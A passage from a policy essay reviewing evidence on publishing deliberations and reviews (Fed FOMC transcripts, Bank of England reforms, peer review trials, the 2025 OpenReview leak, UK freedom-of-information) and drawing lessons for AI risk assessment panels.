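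In 2008, Meade and David Stasavage used this record to publish the first study of the disclosure. They compared 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan once they knew the public would eventually read their words. Meade and Stasavage took this as evidence of conformity. Gardner and Woolley, two political scientists, object that disagreement was already low and fell only slightly. They add that the members who joined in those years were moderates, and that Greenspan may have been seeking more agreement.

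Hansen and colleagues studied the same years but limited their main analysis to the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, so new appointments could not explain the result. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used an algorithm to group words into 40 topics based on which words tend to occur together, then measured how many topics each member covered and how closely members' topics matched.

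The researchers analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members first described the state of the economy, for which they had prepared over several weeks, and then discussed what to do about interest rates. Greenspan opened the second discussion with his own proposal, which gave members more opportunity to conform than they had in the first.

In the policy discussion, members made 15.7% fewer statements after the disclosure and asked 29.4% fewer questions, but they spoke 29.9% more words and used 44.6% more numbers. The typical member made about six statements per meeting before the disclosure and about five, each longer on average, afterward. This looks much like what Greenspan had predicted, except that members also used more numbers.

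These averages could still reflect the economy or the editing of the transcripts, so Hansen and colleagues compared members by experience. Career concerns should make newcomers react more strongly to publicity, because they still have to earn the reputation that someone with decades in the Federal Reserve system already has.

Suppose that a newcomer and a veteran each asked three questions per meeting before the disclosure, and that afterwards the newcomer asked one and the veteran two. A quiet economy or heavier editing of the transcripts could explain why both asked fewer, but not easily why the newcomer's questions fell by one more than the veteran's. That extra fall is the estimated effect of career concerns. The method controls for anything that affected all members equally at a given meeting, and for each member's usual way of speaking. It cannot detect an effect of publicity that was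 the same for everyone, and the estimate would be wrong if something else in late 1993 affected newcomers differently.

The table gives the results for the policy discussion, as percentages of the average before the disclosure. The last column shows how much more or less newcomers changed their behaviour than colleagues with 20 more years of experience did.

| Policy discussion | Average change, all 19 members | Extra change for a newcomer |
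|---|---|---|
| Words | +29.9% | +17.3% (not significant) |
| Statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Numbers used | +44.6% | +77.8% |
| Predicted chance of voicing no dissent | −1.3% (not significant) | +3.5% |

Newcomers withdrew from the exchange more than veterans did, covered fewer topics and became less likely to dissent, which is a conformity effect. In the earlier discussion of the economy, however, they cited more data than before and raised topics their colleagues did not. They seem to have prepared more, which suggests a discipline effect.

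The finding on dissent is less secure than some of the others. Dissent was predicted from the topics a member talked about. When Hansen and colleagues instead used Meade's record of who disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

They also ran the analysis as if the disclosure had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant changed, and found almost no significant effects. But the estimated extra rise in newcomers' use of numbers when discussing the economy was about as large for the false date (47.5%) as for the real one (48.1%). The false-date estimate is imprecise and could be noise, but it still weakens this evidence that newcomers prepared better. The rise in their use of numbers when discussing policy is more convincing, because the false-date estimate for it is negative.

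Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence to weigh discipline against conformity. They counted a member as influential if the topics that member raised predicted what colleagues, especially influential ones, talked about later. After the disclosure, newcomers gained influence compared with veterans. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity, though they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

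That conclusion depends on what the influence score measures. A newcomer who brings better evidence will change what others talk about. But the committee often returns to the same subjects from one meeting to the next, so a newcomer who had only learned to talk about what interested Greenspan could also score well.

### Whether members reasoned less

Gardner and Woolley asked whether publicity had harmed deliberation, which they define as reasoning about the merits of a policy. They compiled a dictionary of words and phrases that people use when they reason, then searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 and counted the sentences containing at least one of them. These made up 14.3% of all sentences before the disclosure and 18.6% after it.

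Gardner and Woolley found that the release of transcripts had no significant effect on how much members reasoned, after allowing for who was in the chair, economic conditions, members' length of service and other factors. Members did reason almost a third more after the change, but the rise had begun in 1987, almost exactly when Greenspan became chairman. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore attribute the new chairman's effect to the new rule. An AI developer that began publishing its panel's records and appointed a new head of safety in the same year would have trouble telling the two effects apart.

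Members did use less informal language at first, but that effect soon faded. Gardner and Woolley also found no change in how often one speaker gave way to another, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in statements and questions that Hansen and colleagues measured. Gardner and Woolley covered 30 years and several chairmen, while Hansen and colleagues followed the same people over a shorter period. The editing of interjections may also have affected the two results differently.

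Counting reasoning terms also cannot show whether members listened, since someone reading a prepared speech may give many reasons without answering anybody. Both studies could therefore be right if members kept arguing their positions but questioned one another less. That would be a loss for a risk panel, because a colleague's question is often how a panel discovers that testers stopped too early.

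People who worked at the Fed disagree about how much the change mattered. Donald Kohn, a staff member in 1993 and later vice chair, said publication impeded discussion "to some extent" but also made members prepare more, according to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026). In Hays's *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Meade says members spoke longer and interrupted less after the disclosure, but she isn't sure they stopped debating. Her research is the main evidence for conformity, so her caution deserves some weight.

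### Conversations before the meeting

The disclosure gave members a reason to hold pre-meetings, but the whole committee was unlikely to gather for one. A 1976 federal law requires many agencies to announce their meetings and hold them in public. The law does not bind this committee, which meets behind closed doors, but members otherwise follow its rules fairly closely. They once discussed how to tell the public that they had started a meeting a day early.

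Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan spoke one-to-one with every governor in the week before each meeting. He came to their offices, explained his view of the economy and said which way he was leaning. The governors all worked in the same Washington buildings, while the regional presidents were scattered across the country. Meyer joined after the disclosure, so his recollection cannot show whether Greenspan began the visits because of it.

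The voting record is consistent with governors settling their differences in private. For much of the period before 1993, governors cast most of the formal dissents. From the disclosure until 2008, when the data used by Iaryczower and colleagues end, they cast almost none. Formal votes were public throughout, so only the publication of the discussion was new. But Greenspan's growing authority could also explain the change, and the pattern was not permanent. *Interrogating confusion at the Fed* (Sahm, 2026) reports that Governor Lisa Cook dissented in October 2026, when the committee voted 10 to 2 to leave rates unchanged.

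Greenspan's private visits to governors cannot explain everything in the transcripts. When Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan, the differences between newcomers and veterans grew stronger. The regional presidents were changing their behaviour too, and there is no sign that he visited them in the same way.

The practice of consulting members before meetings has continued. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until 2026, was known for canvassing his colleagues extensively. Kohn pointed out that this takes away spontaneity too, so ending publication would not by itself bring back open argument.

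### An estimate of whether recommendations improved

Less dissent is harmful if members are hiding good information, but not if they are dropping bad arguments. Iaryczower and colleagues therefore tried to estimate whether members' recommendations improved, using 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008.

The study first confirmed that disagreement fell. Before the disclosure, governors disagreed with the chair by at least a quarter of a percentage point 29% of the time. Afterwards, the rate fell by about 10 percentage points for governors and 4 for regional presidents, after allowing for economic conditions. Someone who only counted disagreements could conclude that publicity had damaged the committee.

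To go further, they built a mathematical model of a member's choice. In the model, the economy is in either a boom, which calls for a higher interest rate, or a recession, which calls for a lower one. Each member receives an imperfect private signal about which it is. A member recommends the higher rate if

Pr(boom | signal) ≥ π + Δ × R

The left side is the probability the member assigns to a boom. The term π is the member's policy bias. A member who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad has a π of 0.5, while one who worries more about inflation has a lower π and recommends the higher rate on weaker evidence. Δ is how much the member cares about reputation, and R is the gain in reputation the member expects from recommending the lower rate instead.

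In the model, outsiders try to identify experts, who always know the state of the economy and have no bias. If the discussion is secret, outsiders see only the committee's decision, which one member's recommendation changes only when the others are evenly split. R is then close to zero, so a regional president with a π of 0.40 favours the higher rate whenever a boom seems at least 40% likely. Once the discussion is public, repeated calls for higher rates begin to look like bias. If Δ × R rises to 0.07, the president will wait until a boom seems 47% likely, which is closer to what an unbiased member would do. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main mechanism behind the result, which is that members suppress their biases when they want to look like experts.

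The disclosure lets Iaryczower and colleagues separate bias from concern for reputation. Many combinations of the two could explain how a member behaved under secrecy. If both stayed the same in 1993 and only the chance to gain reputation changed, the change in a member's behaviour shows how much reputation matters to that member.

They estimate that regional presidents typically leaned towards higher rates and governors towards lower ones, and that publicity moved both towards the middle. Publicity also distorted some recommendations, because members sometimes went against what outsiders expected in order to look well informed, and governors conformed more with the chair. These distortions did less harm than the biases had. Overall, members were more likely to make the right recommendation under transparency, throughout the period from 1970 to 2008.

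Transparency did better than secrecy in recessions but worse in booms. Iaryczower and colleagues say transparency is better for someone who considers the two errors equally bad, so a person who feared inflation far more than recession could reasonably prefer secrecy. As in the Zurich experiment, the choice between transparency and secrecy depends partly on which mistake would do more harm.

The Zurich experiment's results may conflict with this estimate because the students had no policy biases for publicity to correct. Members of a real committee have interests and fixed opinions. On the invented AI risk panel, fear of looking biased might make the developer's three employees more careful about approving its model.

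### The assumptions behind the estimate

Iaryczower and colleagues used staff forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations to infer whether each meeting took place in a boom or a recession. They counted a member as accurate, or "correct", if the member's recommendations tracked that inferred state. They did not check recommendations against later inflation or unemployment.

This method assumes that members' signals are independent given the state of the economy, so agreement among members is evidence that they are accurate. If publicity led some members to copy earlier speakers, the extra agreement could make members look more accurate than they were. Critics of transparency worry about such copying, and it is the main reason to treat the estimate with caution.

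The result also depends on what impresses outsiders. In the model, outsiders admire members who are right and unbiased, so ambition pushes members towards good recommendations. If outsiders rewarded toughness on inflation instead, ambition would make recommendations worse. The data show some evidence of this problem. After the disclosure, regional presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own districts, as if they were speaking to readers at home. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that larger differences between regional economies led to more mistakes under transparency but not under secrecy.

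Two simplifications matter less. Iaryczower and colleagues left preparation out of their model because they think members' large staffs keep them well informed anyway. If Hansen and colleagues are right that publicity made members prepare better, the estimate leaves out a benefit of transparency. The model also assumes that outsiders saw only the committee's decision before 1993, although they could also see formal votes. Iaryczower and colleagues tested a version with public votes and concluded that this simplification had not seriously biased their estimates.

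The model correctly predicts about 69% of individual recommendations, and it fits the data significantly better than a version in which members do not care about reputation. These results support the claim that reputation mattered. They give less support to the claim that recommendations improved, because that claim depends on the model's definition of the right answer.

### Separating free discussion from the decision

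In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to review how open its own rate-setting committee should be. That committee met over two days. On the first, members debated the economy freely, and on the second they read out prepared statements explaining their positions. The Bank recorded both days to help staff write minutes but published no transcripts.

Warsh recommended that the Bank stop recording the first day and publish transcripts of the second after a delay. The minutes would still summarise the first day's debate. The Bank accepted this and in August 2015 committed to an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues consider the arrangement a good use of their findings. Members have already done their thinking by the second day, so publicity does little to inhibit it but still encourages them to prepare sound arguments.

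Under this arrangement, if a member changes sides on the first day, the transcript will contain only the reasons the member gives afterwards. On the hypothetical AI panel, the first vote of three to two and the remark about the launch date would probably go unrecorded, while the final vote and the written dissent would be published. Without a recording of the first day, nobody can ever repeat for the Bank of England the comparison that the Fed's forgotten archive made possible. The Bank could have recorded the first day and protected candour by sealing the recordings for several decades, although members might not have trusted the seal after what happened at the Fed.

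Warsh became chairman of the Fed in 2026 and has favoured a similar change there. In a 2023 interview that Reuters reported in May 2026, he said the Fed should tape and publish only a final round in which members explain their decisions. He argued that members hedge because they "do not want to appear wrong with the benefit of hindsight". The political scientist Sarah Binder warned that people would become suspicious as soon as they learned the Fed was switching off the recorder.

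The Fed does not appear to have changed its policy yet. In June, Warsh announced a task force on communications and expected a review covering transcripts and minutes by the end of the year (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026). In late October, Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, was asking for the opposite reform, earlier publication of the transcripts and the staff's briefing documents (Koroes, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, 2026).

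### What carries over to AI risk panels

The Fed's transcripts are the closest available evidence on what happens when a professional panel's full deliberations are released, with names, after a delay. But they come from one committee that changed its rules once, under one dominant chairman. The studies all use these transcripts, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the same result from several committees would be.

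The five-year delay is the hardest feature to copy. Historians can still use the Fed's transcripts, staff forecasts and background memos after five years, and the public has known the interest rate all along. Five years after an AI risk assessment, the developer will probably have withdrawn the model, and any harm that dissenters warned of may already have happened. Later panels could learn from a delayed transcript how the group reasoned, but publishing it would do little to correct the decision.

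Gardner and Woolley conclude that a five-year delay is long enough to protect deliberation. Hansen and colleagues, however, found that newcomers changed their behaviour despite the delay. The Fed has never released its transcripts immediately or after one year, so its experience cannot show how much protection each extra year adds. The Bank of England's choice of an eight-year delay was also a judgement.

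Members of the Fed's committee also have unusual job security. Governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and regional presidents serve renewable five-year terms. Even so, Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with a family to feed tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors. An employee on an AI panel may depend on the developer for a salary, and an outside expert may hope for another contract. Both have more reason than a Fed governor to avoid a recorded disagreement with the people who pay them.

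Who reads the record matters for the same reason. Publicity may restrain a bias in favour of the company if panel members care most about their standing among independent scientists. But it could make them more loyal if they care most about their employer, much as it made the Fed's regional presidents more attentive to their own districts. Outsiders may also find bias harder to spot on an AI panel. Readers of the Fed's transcripts can compare governors with regional presidents, who lean in opposite directions, but a panel on which most members lean towards releasing the model offers fewer such comparisons.

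The Fed's committee also faces almost the same question eight times a year. Meyer recalled that policy often developed over a couple of meetings, so a member who lost an argument at one meeting could try to influence the next. Newcomers' gains in influence were clearest from one meeting to the next. An AI panel may vote only once before a release, so a member who keeps quiet about the two-hour limit on the tests may have no later meeting at which to raise it. A standing panel that reviewed every new model would be more like the Fed's committee, especially if members could reopen earlier verdicts.

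The Fed's regular decisions also let outsiders judge its members' competence. Data on inflation and employment come out every month, and over several years readers can compare what members said with what happened. A panel that judges the risk of a catastrophe seldom gets such feedback, so its members' reputations would depend mostly on how sensible they sound.

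## Trials and field studies of published peer review

The Fed published its members' words and names together, so its transcripts cannot show whether publishing the words or the names made newcomers more cautious. Scientific journals have tried publishing reviews separately from naming reviewers, sometimes in randomised trials.

When researchers submit a paper, the journal's editor asks two or more experts, called reviewers or referees, whether the evidence supports the claims. The reviewers advise the editor in writing to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. Reviewers of an AI risk assessment do similar work. On the invented cyber-risk panel, the reviewer who asked for longer break-in attempts made the same kind of objection that a journal reviewer might make to an experiment that stopped too early. But journal reviewers usually write alone and do not vote, so peer review is better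 evidence about publishing reviews and dissents than about publishing minutes.

Reviewers of the same manuscript often disagree. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings was only 0.34. Someone who read a single review of an AI risk report would therefore learn little about what other experts would think of it.

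Aczel and colleagues distinguish two reforms that are both called "open peer review". In transparent review, the journal publishes the reviews, usually with the editor's letters and the authors' replies. In signed review, the authors learn who reviewed their paper. A journal can adopt either reform without the other. Signing may make reviewers more careful and polite, and it helps expose conflicts of interest. It may also make reviewers less critical of powerful researchers, and junior reviewers have the most to fear from retaliation.

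### Three randomised trials

In early 1998 the BMJ, a British medical journal, selected two reviewers for each of 125 manuscripts. It picked one at random and asked for permission to tell the authors that reviewer's name, while the other stayed anonymous. Two editors who did not know which reviewer had been asked then scored each review from 1 to 5 on points such as how well it dealt with the study's methods. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports the results. A trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry, published in 2000, tested much the same question. It randomised 408 reviews, all by people who had agreed beforehand that authors could learn their names.

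The BMJ's next trial tested the publication of reviews. By then its reviewers already signed the reviews they sent to authors. For roughly half of 558 manuscripts, the journal told the reviewer that the signed review might also appear on its website if it accepted the paper. In *Effect on peer review*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) compared these reviewers with others whose signed reviews would go only to the authors.

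In the table, the figure for the more open group comes first, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | BMJ, 1999 | British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | BMJ, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Authors would learn the reviewer's name | Authors would learn the reviewer's name | The signed review might go online |
| Editors' quality score | 3.09 v 3.06 | 3.35 v 3.14* | 3.40 v 3.36 |
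| Recommendations | 56% v 51% for publication | 18% v 33% for rejection* | 62% v 57% for acceptance |
| Average time spent | No significant difference | 123 v 99 minutes* | 182 v 157 minutes* |
| Refusals to review | 35% v 23%* | 11% refused in advance to take part | Reviewers agreed before learning their group |

Openness did not harm the reviews in any of the trials, but it barely improved them. The BMJ's researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor, and the largest difference in the table is about half that. Reviews at the British Journal of Psychiatry were also more courteous when authors would learn the reviewer's name, though most anonymous reviews were polite too. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the comparable trials, leaving out the BMJ's 2010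 trial because its comparison group also signed. Signed reviews scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 0.1 points on the BMJ's scale.

Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledged in 1999 that the scale measured a review's content and tone but could not detect its mistakes, so a high score does not mean that the reviewer was right. They cite an earlier trial that is closer to what an AI risk panel needs, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper after the researchers had put deliberate errors into it. Reviewers who expected the authors to learn their names found no more of the errors than anonymous reviewers did. If naming reviewers had a strong discipline effect, this trial should have shown it.

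Named reviewers may also be more lenient. In Bruce and colleagues' pooled results, naming reviewers cut the odds that they recommended rejection by 44%. If anonymous reviewers would reject 40% of papers, named ones would reject about 27%. The trials disagreed considerably, and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 67%. No trial checked whether the papers that named reviewers chose not to reject deserved rejection. Undue leniency would do more harm on a risk panel than at a journal, because other scientists can criticise a weak paper after it is published, but a dangerous model could be released if nobody on the panel objects.

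The extra time reviewers spent is a modest burden. At the BMJ it did not noticeably improve reviews overall, perhaps because reviewers used it to polish their wording. For papers that the journal accepted, van Rooyen and colleagues found that editors rated reviews 0.29 points higher if the reviewer had expected possible publication. But they compared several subgroups and found no such gain for papers that the reviewers had recommended accepting, so the difference may be due to chance.

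Refusals could be a bigger problem. The difference in refusal rates in the 1999 trial was only just statistically significant, and nine of the 44 people who refused to review under their own names gave opposition in principle as their main reason. A general medical journal can usually find another reviewer. But if only ten people could judge whether a model helps with a particular kind of attack, the trial's refusal rates would leave six or seven willing to review under their own names, compared with seven or eight willing to review anonymously.

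In the 2010 trial, 55% of the 1,039 reviewers whom the BMJ approached declined, and van Rooyen and colleagues linked this to the prospect of publication. But reviewers did not know their group when they answered, and almost the same share accepted in both groups. The most common reason given was being too busy, and many reviewers never replied. Some may have declined because the invitation described the study, but every invitation did, so the trial cannot show how many. Nobody who had agreed to review withdrew on learning that the review might go online.

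A journal that insists on naming its reviewers may not lose much, because those who refuse might be among its weaker reviewers. At the British Journal of Psychiatry, people who had refused to be named still wrote reviews, and these scored 2.78 on average, lower than those of either group in the trial. An AI panel that insisted on names could lose more valuable people, because the experts with the most to fear from annoying a developer include those who know its systems best and hope to work with it again.

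Retaliation seems to have been rare at the BMJ. The journal sent a yellow card with every paper, on which reviewers and authors could confidentially report any harm from open review. It received one report in nearly five years. Van Rooyen and colleagues pointed out that reviewers in general medicine come from a very wide pool, so feuds are less likely than in a small field. They urged specialist journals to run their own trials.

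Most of this evidence is old. Bruce and colleagues found 22 trials of peer review reforms of all kinds, of which only seven had appeared since 2004. Evidence from outside medicine is also scarce. Klebel, Traag and colleagues (2025), in *The academic impact of Open Science*, collected 485 studies from all fields on the effects of openness in research, and only 16 dealt with open evaluation. One of the few newer comparisons, *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, found that reviews scored about 5% higher at a journal with open review than at one with anonymous reviewers. The two journals cover different subjects, which could also explain the gap.

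### Publishing reviews without names

None of these trials tested the publication of unsigned reviews. The best evidence on that comes from a pilot at five journals owned by Elsevier, a large scientific publisher. The pilot ran from November 2014 to 2017, except at one journal, where it began in 2012. The journals published the reviewers' reports alongside every article they accepted. Editors told reviewers this when inviting them. Reviewers could not opt out, but they could choose whether to sign their reports. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) covers 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from before and during the pilot.

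Bravo and colleagues found that publishing reviews had no significant effect on willingness to review, once they allowed for a downward trend in accepted invitations. The share of reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% before the pilot to 30.9% during it. But the share was falling year by year as editors sent out more requests, and it fell in a similar way at five comparable Elsevier journals that did not take part.

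Their estimate is fairly precise. Among female professors, the model's comparison group, publication could plausibly have changed a 40% rate of accepting invitations to review to anything between 36% and 43%. People with neither a professorship nor a doctorate, many of them probably young or working outside universities, became more willing to review. They also recommended acceptance more often, so a journal that attracts them may receive gentler reviews. Overall, publication did not significantly change reviewers' recommendations, the time they took or the tone of their reports.

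Only 8.1% of the reviewers agreed to be named, so the pilot mostly shows how people behave when strangers will read their words without knowing who wrote them. Neither the Fed's transcripts nor the Zurich experiment could show this. The chilling effect that critics of openness predict did not appear.

The study was a before-and-after comparison, so it has weaknesses that a randomised trial would avoid. The journals agreed to take part, and their editors may have been unusually keen on openness. Other changes at those five journals around 2014 could have hidden a real effect. The comparison journals reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because journals were not assigned to the two groups at random.

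Bravo and colleagues also did not measure whether reviewers caught mistakes. They used software to rate how positive and how subjective the language was, and a reviewer can leave out the most awkward point without changing the tone. Reviewers also knew that their report would stay private if the journal rejected the paper, so the harshest critics had little reason to expect theirs to be published. Similarly, a developer that published reviews only of the models it released would keep private the reviews that stopped a model.

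The few reviewers who did sign gave noticeably more favourable recommendations. They decided whether to sign after writing their reviews, so this is probably because people are more willing to sign praise. If an AI developer let each panel member choose whether to sign, readers might see signed reassurances next to unsigned warnings and take the warnings less seriously. A rule that either all members sign or none do would prevent this.

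*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) compares 4,244 reviews from two leading machine learning conferences, using AI to annotate them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes the reviews of every paper it receives, while NeurIPS publishes those of accepted papers, and of other papers only if their authors opt in. Neither names its reviewers. ICLR's reviews were about 6.5% more correct and 2.2% more complete, and the two sets were equally good at backing up their criticisms. Unlike most of the trials, this study measured correctness, and it gives no sign that wider publication makes reviews worse. But it is weak evidence that publication makes them better, because the conferences differ in other ways and the reviews came from different years.

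### What journals and their reviewers have accepted

Publishing reviews without names has since become normal at some of the most prestigious journals. *Nature Communications* began publishing them in 2016 if the authors agreed. The share who agreed rose from 60% that year to 70% in 2021, after which the journal made publication compulsory. *Nature* announced the same policy in June 2025. According to *Open science, closed peer review?* (Charness, Dreber and colleagues, 2026), every new *Nature* paper now comes with the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies, but the journal names a reviewer only if both the reviewer and the authors agree.

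During a trial that began in 2016, about 80% of *Nature*'s papers named at least one reviewer. This figure isn't directly comparable with Elsevier's 8.1%, which is the share of reviewers who agreed to be named, because a paper with three reviewers counts if any one of them agrees. If each paper has three reviewers who decide independently, 80% of papers would name someone when about 42% of reviewers agree. At Elsevier's rate, only about 22% of papers would. *Nature*'s reviewers still seem far more willing to be named, perhaps because a connection with a famous journal is good for a career.

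Charness and colleagues surveyed 802 experimental and behavioural economists between July 2020 and January 2021 and found more support for publishing reviews than for naming reviewers. Of the respondents, 55% favoured publishing unsigned reports with the authors' replies and 22% opposed it, while only 27% favoured publishing signed reports and 50% opposed it. Asked whether removing the anonymity of senior reviewers would improve reports, 60% thought it would not be useful and 23% thought it would. Senior reviewers have the least to fear from being named, so respondents might have been even more negative about naming junior ones.

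The economists were less sure that publishing unsigned reports would improve them; 38% expected it to be useful and 41% did not. Many apparently want to read other people's reviews but don't expect reviewers to change, which fits the Elsevier results. Editors and the most active reviewers, who know the system best but also have the most to lose from scrutiny, were warier of reform than the rest.

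Machine-learning researchers are more enthusiastic. Rao and colleagues surveyed 2,385 of them in August and September 2025 through that year's ICLR mailing list, so the sample leaned towards people used to open reviews. Some 89% supported releasing at least the reviews of accepted papers, and about three-quarters had found published reviews useful for papers they had neither written nor reviewed. Nearly half said that the prospect of publication gave them more reason to write a good review, while 15% disagreed. A third of reviewers feared being identified. A few said they toned down reviews to avoid public fights.

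Respondents worried most about rejected papers. Only 27% wanted conferences to release all rejected manuscripts, because reviewers at the next conference might hold the earlier rejection against the paper. For AI risk assessments, the influence of an earlier judgement on a later one is a reason to publish. If one assessor finds a model dangerous and the developer goes to another, the public has good reason to want the second assessor to know what the first found. The second assessor might then follow the first too readily, but could avoid this by writing down an initial judgement before reading the earlier one.

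### The ICLR leak

Less than three months after that survey, ICLR's reviewers lost their anonymity. The conference handles its papers through the website OpenReview, where the reviews of its 2026 papers were already public without names. On the morning of 27 November 2025, the organisers learned that a software fault let users look up the hidden names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. OpenReview fixed the fault about an hour after ICLR heard of it. By then people were circulating a dataset covering more than 10,000 papers, which ICLR put at 45% of the conference.

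The fault affected other conferences too, but ICLR was in the middle of its discussion period, when authors answer their reviewers and reviewers can change their scores. The organisers learned of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders were harassing and intimidating reviewers and offering them bribes. Early the next morning they discovered that one person had posted public comments on 600 papers identifying the reviewers. Some reports suggested that people had known about the fault since 11 November, so the organisers could not tell which score changes to trust.

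They considered starting again with new reviewers but decided this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. Instead, they stopped the discussion and restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period, before the fault appeared. They gave each paper a new area chair, so that anyone who had been pressuring the old one would not know whom to approach. The new area chairs read the original reviews and the discussion so far, and judged how it would probably have ended. OpenReview and the conference banned the person who had spread the names, and the conference rejected papers by members who had tried to collude or had harassed others.

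This repair was possible only because OpenReview had kept the earlier versions of the reviews. An AI developer that saved only the final text of each panel member's opinion would have no earlier versions to restore if it learned that someone had pressured the panel. Some reviewers had changed their scores for good reasons during those weeks, however, and the repair erased those changes along with the suspect ones.

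ICLR eventually decided on 13,763 papers, using 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people. It reported that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, and took this as a sign that the repair had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the right papers were accepted, and a few corrupted decisions would hardly affect the overall pattern. In their accounts, the organisers don't give the number of reviewers who received threats or bribes, but they do say that many of the cases came from outside the ICLR community.

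The reviews were already public before the leak, but on 27 November readers became able to attach names to them. The episode is therefore unusually direct evidence that naming reviewers can expose them to pressure that publishing their reviews had not. It does not show that naming reviewers from the start would cause the same trouble, because ICLR's reviewers wrote expecting to remain anonymous, and some might have written differently or declined to review if they had expected to be named. The BMJ named its reviewers to authors for years with almost no reports of harm.

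Some researchers drew the opposite lesson and called for fully open review, according to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026). If everyone's name is public, nobody gains an advantage by stealing a list of names. But an author with a paper under review would still know which reviewers to threaten or bribe.

Timing seems to have mattered a great deal. The same fault exposed reviewers for ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, but they had finished nearly all of their work. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) called the effect "very minor" in comparison, with only a small number of late reviews open to influence. A developer that wants to name its panel could therefore wait until the verdict is final, when threats and bribes can no longer change it. Waiting does not protect panel members from revenge afterwards. NeurIPS had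 already made its decisions for the year, but its *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* still warned that anyone who used the leaked names to harass or retaliate against reviewers could face a ban.

### Experts whom readers can recognise

Reviewers can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tested whether software could match an unsigned review to a paper by the same reviewer, using only the technical content and writing style of documents that journals already publish. They took signed reviews from a publishing platform, removed the names and other obvious clues, and gave the software a list of candidate papers for each review, typically about 414 from the same broad field. The software ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of reviews, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A stronger version did so for 56.4%.

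The test was easier than the task would often be in practice, because the right paper was always on the list and the reviewers, who had signed their reviews, had no reason to disguise themselves. Finding the paper also leaves several co-authors as possible reviewers. However, the software still made connections after another AI system had rewritten the text to hide the writer's style. Changing the style doesn't remove a reviewer's habitual concerns, such as a statistical problem they always ask about.

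Such software would have a much easier task with a publicly named panel of five than with 414 candidate papers, especially if it could use everything each member has published. The Elsevier pilot found that publication did little harm when reviewers could hide their identity. An AI developer cannot assume the same result if its reviewers know that readers will recognise them. Even if their published reviews were unsigned, these reviewers could be more lenient, as reviewers who signed were in some of the trials.

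A developer could make reviewers harder to recognise by drawing them from a larger pool and keeping the list of those it chose private, although readers would then be unable to check for conflicts of interest. It could also ask someone to merge the reviewers' objections into a single document, so that no passage belongs to one person. The editor might soften the objections, so each reviewer should confirm that the document still includes their point. An organisation could also sign in place of its staff, as METR does with its reviews of AI risk reports. The organisation then has a reputation to protect, and a developer that dislikes the review has no single author to blame.

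Journreviewers are also usually anonymous to authors, though not to the editor, so they can criticise a powerful scientist without being identified. Most developers lack this protection. A developer that runs its own panel is both author and editor, so it picks the reviewers, reads their drafts and knows who dissented. Removing names before publication hides the panel members from outsiders, but the three employees on the hypothetical panel probably worry more about their managers. To keep their names from the company, an independent body would have to collect the reviews and pass them on without names, and even then the managers might recognise an employee they work with every day.

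## Interviews, inquiries and case law on freedom of information

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for its records, so they test whether people stop writing things down because others might read them. Peer review cannot test this because a journal reviewer has to write a review, whereas an official can advise a minister by phone and leave nothing on file.

Such a law could do harm by making officials less candid in their advice, or by leading them to give the same advice without recording it. In the first case, nobody on the invented cyber-risk panel would mention the two-hour limit on the tests. In the second, members would discuss the limit properly and reach a sound verdict, but their file wouldn't explain it.

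### What British officials told researchers

The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act took effect in 2005. Hazell, Worthy and Glover, in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government*, studied its effects between January 2007 and June 2009. They carried out interviews, surveyed people who had made requests, and analysed press coverage and appeal decisions. The Ministry of Justice, which then oversaw the Act, provided part of their funding.

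The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell, Constitution Unit, UCL* (2015) records Hazell's summary of what his unit had heard about whether the Freedom of Information Act had a chilling effect. The unit had asked about this in interviews with 100 people for one study and 20 more for a project on how government makes policy. Ministers strongly believed that the Act had such an effect. Officials took a more balanced view, because they knew that any particular piece of advice was unlikely to be requested. Hazell had found no strong evidence that the Act itself caused a chill. Records had got worse in some places, but shrinking resources and the move to electronic files could also explain that.

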